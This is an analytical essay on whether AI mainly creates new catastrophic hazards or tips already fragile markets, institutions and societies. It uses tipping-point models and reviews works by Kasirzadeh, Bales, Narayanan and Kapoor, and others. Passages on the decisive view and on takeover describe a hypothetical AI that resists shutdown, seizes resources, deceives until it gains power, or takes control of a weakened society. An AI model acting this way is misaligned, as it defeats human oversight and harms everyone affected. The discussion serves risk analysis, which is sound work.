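# AI as the factor that tips already fragile systems

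## Thresholds, triggers and fragile systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do large-scale harm in two broad ways. It could create dangers that would not exist without it, such as a highly capable system that takes control from the people running it. Or it could add some pressure to a market, a body of software, a health service or an election that was already close to failing. It is unclear which matters more, and the answer affects whether safety work should concentrate on AI systems or on the institutions around them.

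A system is fragile when a small extra disturbance can cause a large failure, which makes the effect of added pressure hard to reason about. People who study lakes, ice sheets and financial crises have worked on such systems for decades, and most of the concepts for judging AI's role come from their work.

### Stress, trigger, buffer and amplification

A bank owns bonds that lose value for several years. This is a stress, a slow pressure that brings a system closer to failure. The bank's capital and cash are its buffer, the spare capacity that absorbs a disturbance. One morning a newspaper reports the losses. The report is the trigger, the event that finally sets off the failure. Depositors see a queue outside the bank and join it, and the longer queue draws more depositors. This is amplification, the process by which a system makes an initial disturbance larger. If the bonds have lost enough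 value, the bank cannot pay everyone, every depositor has a good reason to leave, and the bank closes even without a newspaper story. That level of losses is the threshold, or tipping point, which is the level of stress beyond which a system moves by itself into a different state that is hard to reverse.

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model in which crises arise from a combination of stresses and triggers. Stresses, such as rising inequality or accumulating debt, develop over years and decades, while triggers occur over days and months. Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024), a summary of the same work, gives an assassination, a major bankruptcy and a devastating storm as examples of triggers. Stresses are somewhat predictable because they are slow, but triggers are mostly unpredictable. The model joins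 the two with a multiplication sign because a crisis requires both and the trigger multiplies the effect of the stress. It makes little sense to ask what share of a product comes from one of its factors, and the same applies to asking what percentage of a disaster AI caused.

Lawrence and colleagues also allow for a "last straw" case, in which the trigger is the final increment of the stress. AI may often fit this case because its capabilities change over months, which is fast for a stress but too steady for a trigger. The same tool can strain a system for a year before one more week of strain pushes it past its threshold.

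Stress and trigger don't explain why the same event can ruin one system and barely harm another. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) criticizes early writing on global catastrophes for treating risk and hazard as nearly the same thing, equating the risk of an asteroid with the asteroid itself. The paper defines a hazard as the event or process that could directly cause the harm, and vulnerability as the property of the system that determines how large the catastrophe will be. Amplification is a separate process that starts only once the hazard has struck. The paper's small-scale example is the container ship *Ever Given*, which blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. People's responses can also amplify the harm. When food prices jump, governments restrict exports to protect their citizens, which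 usually raises prices further.

The last part of the framework is latent risk, which is dormant under present conditions but becomes active under others. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate it with a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying would keep temperatures down, but if it stopped suddenly, the planet would warm very quickly. Dependence on AI could create the same kind of risk. If a firm lets go of the people who know how to do a job by hand, the loss doesn't show until the software fails.

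They discuss AI only briefly in their paper, as a hazard that arises inside the global system. They add that its effects could grow towards catastrophe well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, by destabilising societies and economies (an idea close to what others call accumulative risk) or by worsening biological and nuclear dangers. Their distinction between hazard and vulnerability is the most useful part here, because it means AI can contribute to a disaster without being the hazard.

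### The ball in the valley

Feedback occurs when a system's state affects its own later state. Stabilising feedback dampens a change, as when a shop with too much stock cuts its prices and sells the excess. Destabilising feedback enlarges a change, as when a queue at a bank alarms other customers and they join it. Both papers illustrate this with a ball on a landscape. The ball sits in a valley and rolls back after every knock if stabilising feedback dominates, but runs downhill if destabilising feedback does. In Lawrence and colleagues' drawing, stress makes the valley shallower and a trigger knocks the ball out of it.

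The picture has a standard equation behind it:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here x is the state of the system, h is the stress, and dx/dt is how fast the state changes. The system stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping cascades* (2020) models parts of the climate with an equation of this form. For each part, h grows in proportion to global warming and reaches its critical value when warming reaches that part's limit.

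With no stress (h = 0), the resting points are x = −1, x = 0 and x = 1. The points at −1 ("working") and 1 ("failed") are valley floors, and the point at 0 is a crest, where the ball balances until something disturbs it. The height of the landscape is V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx, and the ball always rolls towards lower V. The crest is 0.25 higher than the working floor, and this barrier holds the system in place.

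Raising h tilts the landscape towards failure. The working floor and the crest move towards each other, and at h = √(4/27), or about 0.385, they meet and the valley disappears. The ball then needs no knock. It rolls off to the failed state, by now at x = 1.15, and stays there. Solving the equation at several levels of stress gives these values:

| Stress h | Share of the critical stress | Height of the barrier | Single push that tips the system |
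|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 26% | 0.158 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 52% | 0.082 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 78% | 0.025 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | 91% | 0.007 | 0.29 |
| 0.385 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the row for h = 0.30, the barrier has lost 90% of its height, although the stress is still more than a fifth short of its critical value. An observer might well report that all is fine, because the system still works and its state has moved only from −1 to −0.79.

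Whether ordinary shocks are now enough depends on their size. A single sudden push has to be a bit under half as large as before. Continual small random shocks are more dangerous than that comparison suggests, because the average wait before they carry the ball over the crest grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. In the standard formula, the wait is roughly proportional to e^(barrier/D), where D measures the strength of the shocks. When D = 0.025, lowering the barrier from 0.25 to 0.025 shortens the wait by a factor of several thousand.

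The table also shows why AI's effect depends on how stressed the system already is. Suppose AI adds 0.05 to the stress. If h starts at zero, this removes about a fifth of the barrier, and the system remains very safe. If h starts at 0.30, it removes about three-quarters of the remaining barrier. Someone could therefore measure AI's effect on a healthy system perfectly and still learn little about its effect on a weak one.

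These numbers don't carry over to a real bank or a real election. The value 0.385 depends on the choice of units. *Modelling nonlinear dynamics of interacting tipping elements on complex networks* (2020), which describes a software package for simulating linked systems, uses other coefficients in the same equation and gets a threshold of 0.19. Even in the climate model the critical temperatures are very uncertain, and nobody has measured h for an electorate. Real thresholds also depend on several conditions at once. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues argue in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* that, depending on temperature, rainfall and fire, the Amazon rainforest might survive people clearing 50% of it or collapse at 20%, although the threshold is commonly given as 40%. Two qualitative results do seem to carry over. Protection can run out well before the threshold,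 with little outward sign, and one pressure can reduce how much of another a system can bear.

### Thresholds and steep curves

Removing all the stress after the system has tipped returns h to zero, but the ball stays in the failed state at x = 1, which is still a valley floor. That valley disappears only when h falls to −0.385, so full recovery takes a reduction in stress twice as large as the increase that tipped the system. Researchers call this hysteresis. *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks* (2025) describes the same loop, in which the system jumps up at one critical value and drops back down at a different one. Once fertiliser run-off has turned a clear, shallow lake murky, clearing it typically means cutting the run-off far below the level at which the water first turned, as Abrams and colleagues point out.

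As pressure rises, a steep curve can look like a threshold. Waiting times in a hospital climb very fast as the last beds fill, and a few extra patients can cause chaos. When those patients go home, waiting times come down along the same curve. The hospital is fragile because a small disturbance causes a large failure, but it need not have crossed a threshold in the strict sense. Removing the last bit of pressure is enough for the hospital to recover, but not for a lake that has crossed a threshold.

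The loop gain, g, helps to tell the two apart. It measures how much further change one unit of change produces after going once around the feedback loop. If g is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before and the total settles at 1/(1 − g) times the original disturbance. A gain of 0.5 doubles the disturbance and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1 or more, the change keeps itself going. By Abrams and colleagues' figures for Arctic sea ice, one degree of warming melts about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, and the darker sea then absorbs enough sunlight to add another 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. If that ratio held on every round, one degree would become between 1.4 and 2 degrees. That amplification would be serious but limited, and Abrams and colleagues doubt that Arctic sea ice has a true tipping point.

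Amplification doesn't require a threshold, as Arnscheidt and colleagues say. An AI tool that raised the gain of a feedback loop from 0.5 to 0.9 would make every disturbance five times worse without tipping the system. Raising the gain from 0.9 to 1.0 would be a smaller change, but it would tip the system.

### Three ways to tip

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, sorted tipping by its mechanism. In the best-known mechanism, slow stress makes the valley disappear, as it does at h = 0.385. In another, a shock throws the ball over the crest while the valley is still there. Their own contribution was to analyse a less obvious mechanism, in which the valley survives but moves too fast for the system to keep up.

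In their simplest model, the resting point drifts at speed r and the system closes any gap between itself and the resting point at rate m, so it lags behind by r/m. The system tips if this lag exceeds R, the furthest it can stray and still recover. The speed of the change causes the tipping, since no level of stress along the way is too high in itself. With m = 0.5 per year, a drift of two units per year produces a lag of four units, and a drift of one unit per year produces a lag of two. A system that can recover from a lag of two units but not four would survive the slower change and tip under the faster one, even though both end in the same place.

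The equation above cannot produce this effect, because its crest never moves past the ball's original resting place. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, had to tilt a standard model to get it. They think the mechanism is common in practice, since human activity now changes conditions quickly almost everywhere. They add that a system can pass its critical level and come back unharmed if it does so quickly relative to the system's own pace. They also say that reversing the change too quickly can itself cause tipping, if the system has adapted to the new conditions and cannot readjust fast enough. Hospitals or power companies that had reorganised themselves around AI might be in that position if the AI were suddenly withdrawn. This is conjecture, but it matters for any emergency plan that relies on switching everything off.

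Slow stress reduces the size of the shock a system can withstand, until a shock of ordinary size is enough to push it into a different state. This is usually what people mean when they say that something "tipped" a fragile system, and it is why the last event tends to get more of the blame than it deserves.

### What AI can do to a fragile system

AI can act on a fragile system in four ways. It can add stress, for example by sending volunteer programmers more reports of software flaws than they can handle. It can supply the trigger, such as a fabricated recording released two days before a vote. It can remove a buffer, as when a company dismisses the staff who used to step in when the machines failed. And it can increase amplification, as it would if thousands of investors relied on the same model and all received a signal to sell in the same minute.

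Triggers attract the most attention because they have a date and often a culprit. Lost buffers are probably the hardest to notice, since spare capacity looks like waste until something goes wrong. Arnscheidt and colleagues trace much of the growth in global vulnerability to a preference for efficiency over resilience, along with denser connections, falling diversity and reliance on technology that no single person understands. They expect AI in farming to increase that reliance. None of these trends began with AI, so it is hard to say how much of any weakness is due to AI.

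In all four roles, AI is one of the forces acting on the system that tips, which is a market, a hospital or a political system. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies the same mathematics to an AI system that itself jumps from safe to dangerous behaviour. That would be a new hazard, a source of harm that would not exist without AI, whatever the state of the system it affects.

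AI could also play the opposite of each of the four roles. It could relieve overworked staff, catch a fraud before it spreads, add spare capacity to a laboratory, or slow a panic by quickly giving people accurate information. Nothing in the theory favours the harmful roles over the helpful ones. The wider literature on linked crises has a similar dispute. *Understanding polycrisis* reports critics' arguments that economic and political buffers absorb a good deal, and that crises often prompt new solutions and closer cooperation instead of feeding on each other as the theory expects.

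The two directions can occur together. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. AI that links and standardises the parts of a system might similarly make small failures less common but the rare large failure worse. If so, a few calm years after its introduction would be weak evidence that the system is safe.

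### When "tipping point" is the wrong word

A picture this tidy can seem to fit everything. *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) reviewed how different disciplines define "tipping point". In 2023 its lead author, Manjana Milkoreit, objected that scholars now overuse the term for social change. Her objection has force because voters, regulators and investors, unlike a lake, can see trouble coming and change course. Abrams and colleagues, including Milkoreit, observe that social scientists have studied contagion between people closely but have paid less systematic attention to whether there is a threshold and whether the new state lasts.

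They would reserve the term for changes with three properties: feedback strong enough to keep the change going, a threshold, and persistence. If any of these is weak or missing, they call the change an important transition rather than tipping. The spread of smartphones doesn't qualify because it had no sharp threshold, although it had strong network effects and locked people in. Gradual global warming doesn't qualify either because, on their account, it lacks feedback that would keep it going by itself. Hodbod and other colleagues similarly ask for empirical evidence of feedback, abruptness and more than one stable state before anyone speaks of social tipping.

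Applying the test to AI means asking several questions about each case. What is the feedback loop, and is there evidence that it can sustain itself? At what level of stress does the system's behaviour change, and has anyone observed that change or only assumed it? Would the system recover if the AI were later removed? If a social system would not recover, is it kept in the new state by sunk costs, habit, repression or something else? Abrams and colleagues treat persistence as a matter of degree, from ice sheets that would not regrow for millennia to users who could abandon a communication platform if enough of them left together.

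A share-price crash that reverses within the hour does not meet the persistence criterion, however much money people lose. Lawrence and colleagues would call this a crisis, in which the ball leaves its valley and rolls back. They add that another crisis is likely if the valley is still shallow.

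## Whether AI creates new dangers or worsens old weaknesses

Early writing on AI catastrophe mostly describes a single event in which a developer builds a system far more capable than any person, and the system pursues a goal nobody intended and takes control before anyone can stop it. Such a system would be a new hazard. Other writers expect AI to do most of its damage by weakening institutions that are already weak. Both sides argue mainly from scenarios because neither kind of catastrophe has happened.

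### Catastrophe as a single event

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2002 that people might give the first superintelligent machine goals that lead it to annihilate them. He argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any aim, and that most aims are easier to achieve for a system that has plenty of resources and that nobody can switch off. A machine built only to make paperclips would therefore have reason to resist shutdown and seize factories and power stations, even without malice towards people. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith bases his argument on power-seeking in general and does not assume a machine that outperforms people at everything.

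Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, groups such arguments under the decisive hypothesis. On this hypothesis, existential risk from AI is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She quotes Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), as seeing catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that together are bad.

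Ord fits the label imperfectly, because he also counts permanent dictatorship and unrecoverable collapse as existential catastrophes, and either could take decades to arrive. A long decline can also have a decisive moment, after which recovery is impossible. So the two sides disagree less about speed than about whether the main cause of a catastrophe would be the power of the AI or the weakness of whatever it acts on.

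### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller harms from AI, each survivable, gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

She divides the process into four stages. The first is a perturbation, a small disturbance such as a bug in one AI model. The second is propagation, in which the disturbance spreads to other systems that depend on that model, much as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. In the third stage, the cascade, the disturbance grows. One AI system may rely on another's faulty output and produce further errors, or an error may grow as it passes through a feedback loop. The last stage is a catastrophic transition, in which the system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

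A decisive catastrophe could pass through the same stages as an accumulative one, but a single superintelligent system would cause the disturbance and affect almost everything at once, and nothing would be able to restrain it. In an accumulative catastrophe, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt some part of the economy, politics or the military. The effects spread along particular connections and reinforce one another.

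Her illustration, set in 2040, is called the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, governments focus on domestic problems, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

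The scenario supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because its trigger is so large. Kasirzadeh claims that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently weakened world. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy world, so the scenario cannot show how much of the collapse is due to the earlier weakening. A better illustration would start with a disturbance that societies ordinarily survive, such as a regional blackout, and show why they failed to survive it this time.

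She also doesn't say where the thresholds lie. In a footnote, she lists what would help to set them, including historical precedent, expert opinion and constant monitoring, but she leaves the thresholds' values to other work. This is a serious gap, because without a threshold nobody can tell a society that is approaching collapse from one that is merely getting worse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but most of those economies and supply chains recovered, so it is poor evidence of irreversible collapse.

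Other writers quickly took up the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative, and puts mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge in the accumulative group. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses the hypothesis to argue that damage to the labour market could cascade into catastrophe. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends it to everyday use of AI, where harm may build up through repetition even if no single event clearly breaks a rule. It explicitly presents its central scenario as an illustration, not evidence. Most of this literature is also illustrative, and has so far proposed more pathways to harm than it has measured.

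### Bales's polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues more carefully for a related danger. He sets aside the decisive scenario by assuming that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agent has boundless ambitions like those of the paperclip machine. He then asks whether AI could still lead to catastrophe, and breaks the answer into three claims.

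The first claim, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, falling wages or employment, and the concentration of wealth and power. This is the easiest claim to accept, though the evidence is uneven. He concedes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. But the paper, finished in February 2025, describes the cyber abilities of language models as rudimentary, which is no longer true.

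He argues that accidents happen without AI too, so AI makes things worse only if it causes more harm than the systems it replaces. It could make more mistakes but be cheap enough that firms use it anyway. Or, like the ladders tied together, it could fail less often but on a larger scale.

INTERACTION is the claim that these harms do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales's main reason is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with others. Suppose a government can handle ten emergencies a month. It can cope with seven cyberattacks or seven outbreaks of unrest, but if both come in the same month, four emergencies go unanswered. This kind of interaction occurs only when the harms draw on the same capacity. Harms that call on different staff and different budgets may simply add up.

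Bales describes four ways in which AI could reduce the capacity to respond:

- **It could undermine the social contract.** He draws on Peter Turchin, and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that rising inequality drives more people to compete for places in the elite. Those who fail turn against the system and find support among people whom inequality has alienated. The conflict weakens the state.
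- **It could exhaust institutions.** At its peak, Covid left the British health system little spare capacity. A long run of disasters can also leave people too tired and defeatist to use the resources they still have.
- **It could insulate elites from the damage.** People who can pay for a private hospital and a gated community have less reason to fix the public hospital or the unrest outside.
- **It could degrade public information.** If people believe false reports and distrust accurate ones, they struggle to agree on what the problem is, let alone on a solution.

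These mechanisms don't all work in the same direction. Damage to the social contract could partly counteract elite inaction, because unrest bad enough to frighten elites would give them a strong reason to act.

The final claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales gives three routes. Power could become so concentrated that a few states, companies or dictators keep control indefinitely. People could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody controls society's direction, and the systems might pursue measurable targets such as economic output at the expense of what people care about. AI could also take over deliberately. Two of these routes end in a lasting bad order, whereas Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in breakdown. This is in some tension with INTERACTION, which depends on states losing capacity, because a dictatorship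 with complete surveillance is a very capable state. Bales answers that some states could weaken as others strengthen, or that states could weaken first and so make a coup possible.

He claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve more work, and he compares it to the lists of possible failures that NASA engineers make before a mission. He also sets AI's benefits aside. AI might strengthen cyber defence more than attack, make governments more capable, or cause an early accident that leads to good regulation. Leaving these out is reasonable when the aim is to describe how things could go badly, but it means the model can't be used to estimate a probability. Three plausible claims can also be jointly unlikely. If each had a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be less than 3%. That would still be alarming for an existential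 catastrophe, but it would not justify predicting one.

### AI as a risk factor

Someone can think that AI worsens old dangers without expecting a takeover or a general collapse. Ord defines an existential risk factor as something that may not be an existential risk itself but raises the probability of a catastrophe or weakens the response to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival but could push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons.

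Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied this idea to AI before chatbots came into wide use. They traced separate pathways to each commonly discussed danger. Rivalry over AI could raise tensions between nuclear states. Recommendation algorithms could spread falsehoods that make people less willing to accept vaccines in a pandemic or to act on climate change. Competition could lead developers to cut corners on safety, raising the risk from a later, much more capable AI. They found almost nothing that AI would add to the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes, apart from a generally weaker response.

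These effects can matter even if there is no threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 1.1%. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such war would rise from about 39% to 42%. That would be a very large harm, even if no system was close to tipping when AI arrived. This makes the risk-factor position easier to defend than the accumulative hypothesis, which also requires harms to reinforce one another until a system fails.

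Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that AI can increase existing risks through many channels, but not that it increases them overall. They say that AI could also help people prevent and respond to catastrophes, and that they do not try to work out whether it does more to reduce these risks or increase them.

### Boundaries without numbers

In March 2026, sustainable finance researchers Thomä and Caldecott proposed "Silicon Boundaries" in *Understanding, anticipating, and managing the societal instability*. A Silicon Boundary is the point at which the contribution of AI and related technologies to social instability outweighs their benefits. The concept is modelled on the planetary boundaries that environmental scientists use for matters such as climate change and freshwater.

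The first framework has nine categories, including information integrity, social cohesion, financial stability and the environment. Thomä and Caldecott counted over thirty individual boundaries, and the project's current page, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, lists 45. None has a value yet, so the report has question marks where a climate chart would show 1.5 degrees. The group is still working out usable thresholds and indicators.

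The missing numbers are excusable because the project is at the start of a three-year programme, but its definition of a boundary is a bigger problem. The level at which costs exceed benefits is a break-even point, and a society can pass it smoothly and return by using less of the technology. Thomä and Caldecott say that crossing a boundary "can" set off abrupt or irreversible change, so it is unclear how many of the 45 boundaries involve a tipping point.

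The boundaries also move. Thomä said at the launch that regulation, digital literacy and robust institutions push them outwards, while weak institutions bring them closer (Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns*, 2026). This is sensible, but it makes the proposal hard to test, because if a country adopts a lot of AI and nothing breaks, one can always say that its boundary must have moved. To rule this out, researchers would have to state the boundary's position in advance, using measurements of institutions rather than the outcome.

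### Does a capable enough AI need a weak society?

A defender of the decisive view can reply that a sufficiently capable adversary does not need the system to be fragile. In the ball-and-valley model, a single push of 1.00 tips even an unstressed system, and a superintelligent machine might push much harder than that. Unlike a storm or a bank run, it could also plan, waiting for a good moment, searching for weaknesses and creating one if it found none. Against such an opponent, calmer politics and better-staffed hospitals would offer little protection, though they would be worth having for other reasons.

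Bales argues that AI takeover is easier in a society already weakened by polycrisis. If people have handed most decisions to AI systems, those systems need less ability to seize what remains. An attempt is also less risky for them, so even a system only moderately inclined to seek power might try. A divided and exhausted society is also less likely to notice the danger, agree that it is real and organise a defence. Bales admits that a polycrisis might also make people warier of AI, but doubts that this would outweigh society's reduced ability to respond.

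The two arguments are compatible, and the same model shows where each applies. A push of 0.67 is enough to tip a society under a stress of 0.20, while tipping a healthy society takes a push of 1.00. Society's condition therefore decides the outcome only when the force AI can apply is between those values. An AI that can push with a force of 1.2 tips both societies, and one limited to 0.5 tips neither. If the available force doubled every year, AI would cross the range in about seven months, and society's weakness would matter only during that time. If progress slowed inside the range, the weakness could matter for decades. Nobody knows where the real range lies, but the importance of the weakness depends on how long AI stays strong enough to threaten a weak society and too weak to threaten a strong one.

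Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, makes a related point in a comment on an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They describe several ways humanity might survive AI, including a technical plateau, where AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. Vredenburgh objects that a plateau removes only the decisive risk. Accumulative risk (she calls it "aggregative") comes from the pervasive use of connected systems, and it could keep growing after the technology stopped improving.

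She uses the financial crisis as her model. For decades banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. This borrowing covered the shortfalls and hid the warning signs, so failures did not lead to stricter rules. She concludes that accidents are less likely to prompt a ban on AI when the risk is accumulative, and that stress tests like those central banks use would be more informative than waiting for something to go wrong.

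Vredenburgh also explains why caution might fail when decisions are made one at a time. Suppose each of a hundred uses of AI carries an independent 0.1% chance of disaster. Each use looks acceptable, especially if it brings large benefits, but together they carry a chance of about 10%. A rule that forbids serious risks would therefore allow each use even though it would forbid all hundred together. She notes that this can also happen with decisive risk, when each slightly more advanced system adds a little to the danger.

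### Will people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two accounts of AI catastrophe for leaving out resistance: one by Kasirzadeh, and the "gradual disempowerment" scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which people slowly lose influence to AI. He argues that in both, feedback loops only reinforce the harm, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers recently struck for rules on AI, which suggests that people would resist.

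The criticism is fair to the MISTER story, in which people protest only after the power has gone out, but slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh's general account, which allows for temporary recoveries. Resistance also may not make catastrophe less likely. Jedlička himself expects that fear of advanced AI could cause the worst disruption before the technology arrives, much as fear alone can start a bank run. Protest could therefore stabilise the system by forcing a government to slow down or compensate workers, or it could be the unrest that finally overwhelms that government.

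The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that institutions will cope. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as normal technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies because people and organisations had to change how they worked. They expect AI to act as an "amplifier of existing instabilities", worsening inequality, distrust and the concentration of power. They relate this to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but her account still relies heavily on attackers, while they worry about ordinary companies pursuing profit. They also differ from her in thinking the result is unlikely to be existential.

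Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue that if a system followed orders as literally as the paperclip machine does, it would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The obvious objection is that a system might behave well until it has enough power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. Anyone who doubts that developers can do so has a strong reason to keep taking the decisive hypothesis seriously.

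Narayanan and Kapoor's case about fragile systems depends mostly on speed. In the model where the valley moves, a system survives if it can keep up, and they are in effect predicting that institutions will. They cite the stock-market crash of May 2010, after which regulators introduced new curbs on trading. However, their evidence for slow adoption is now old. It includes an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have already disproved some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. It also names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk, an area where one failure could do immense damage before institutions could learn from it.

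### What the cases should show

A single crash or cyberattack is consistent with almost all of these positions. They differ more on what happens afterwards and on whether the same AI does more damage in weak systems than in strong ones. The decisive hypothesis is the hardest to test this way. Its supporters expect the danger to come from AI systems more capable than those involved in any case so far, so a run of mild cases would not refute it.

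| Position | What the cases should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Society recovers from the harm that today's AI does, and the cases reveal little about a later takeover | AI far too weak to take control contributes to a lasting collapse |
| Accumulative | Each shock leaves systems weaker, and damage spreads from one sector to another | Systems recover fully between shocks, or come back stronger |
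| Polycrisis | Harms that draw on the same staff or budget do more damage together than the sum of each alone | Harms merely add up, or one prompts reforms that reduce the others |
| Risk factor | AI raises the odds of older dangers such as war and pandemics, whether or not anything tips | AI helps prevention and response at least as much |
| Silicon Boundaries | Instability outweighs AI's benefits beyond some level of use, and that level is lower where institutions are weak | Benefits keep pace with the harm at every level of use, or the strength of institutions makes no difference |
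| Normal technology | Old weaknesses explain most of the harm, and institutions adapt in time | Harm outruns adaptation, or AI causes a disaster where there was no prior weakness |

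## AI traders and investors in simulated markets

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index dropped by almost 1,000 points but closed only 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Computer programs drove much of the selling, so the Flash Crash shows that markets could fail this way years before anyone traded with today's AI.

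The market was fragile before the crash began. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the US futures regulator, describes traders who had been nervous all day about bad economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers. Then one firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. The European news had put the market under stress, the remaining buyers were its buffer, and the sale triggered the crash.

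The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology reported in *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading means the market can absorb more sales. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. According to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. A program using the 9% rule would respond to that volume by selling about 2,400 more contracts, twelve times what the high-frequency traders had absorbed. Some in the industry doubted the official explanation, as Euromoney's *Securities trading*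 reported.

Prices recovered too quickly for the crash to count as tipping in the strict sense. But if a one-line rule can help cause a crash like this, the question is whether AI would make such crashes more frequent or deeper. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) warned that AI could undermine financial stability through malicious use, misinformation and misalignment (pursuing goals its users did not intend). Several research teams have since tested parts of this warning by putting large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into simulated markets.

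### Errors that do not cancel out

A market can price a company well even if most of its traders are poor judges, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. This works only if the mistakes are independent. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make independent mistakes. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and true value, recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions.

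For each model, they estimated how strongly its trades responded to the gap between price and value. Buying what is cheap and selling what is expensive pushes the price in the right direction, so they set that part aside and examined the remainder. The remainder isn't always a mistake, but it is the part of a trade that doesn't correct the price. If it varies by σ² for a single trader, and the average correlation between traders is ρ, the average across N traders varies by:

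(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, leaving the second as a fixed floor. Ross and colleagues found a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

| Number of traders | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 1,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0100 |

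Going from 10 traders to 1,000 would remove 99% of the variance if their errors were independent, but here it removes only about 10%. Even an unlimited number of these AI traders would cancel out errors only about as well as two traders with independent errors.

The figure for 1,000 traders is an extrapolation, since Ross and colleagues checked the formula only for groups of up to eight. It may also be too optimistic, because they measured the correlation between different models, and a thousand copies of one model would probably behave more alike.

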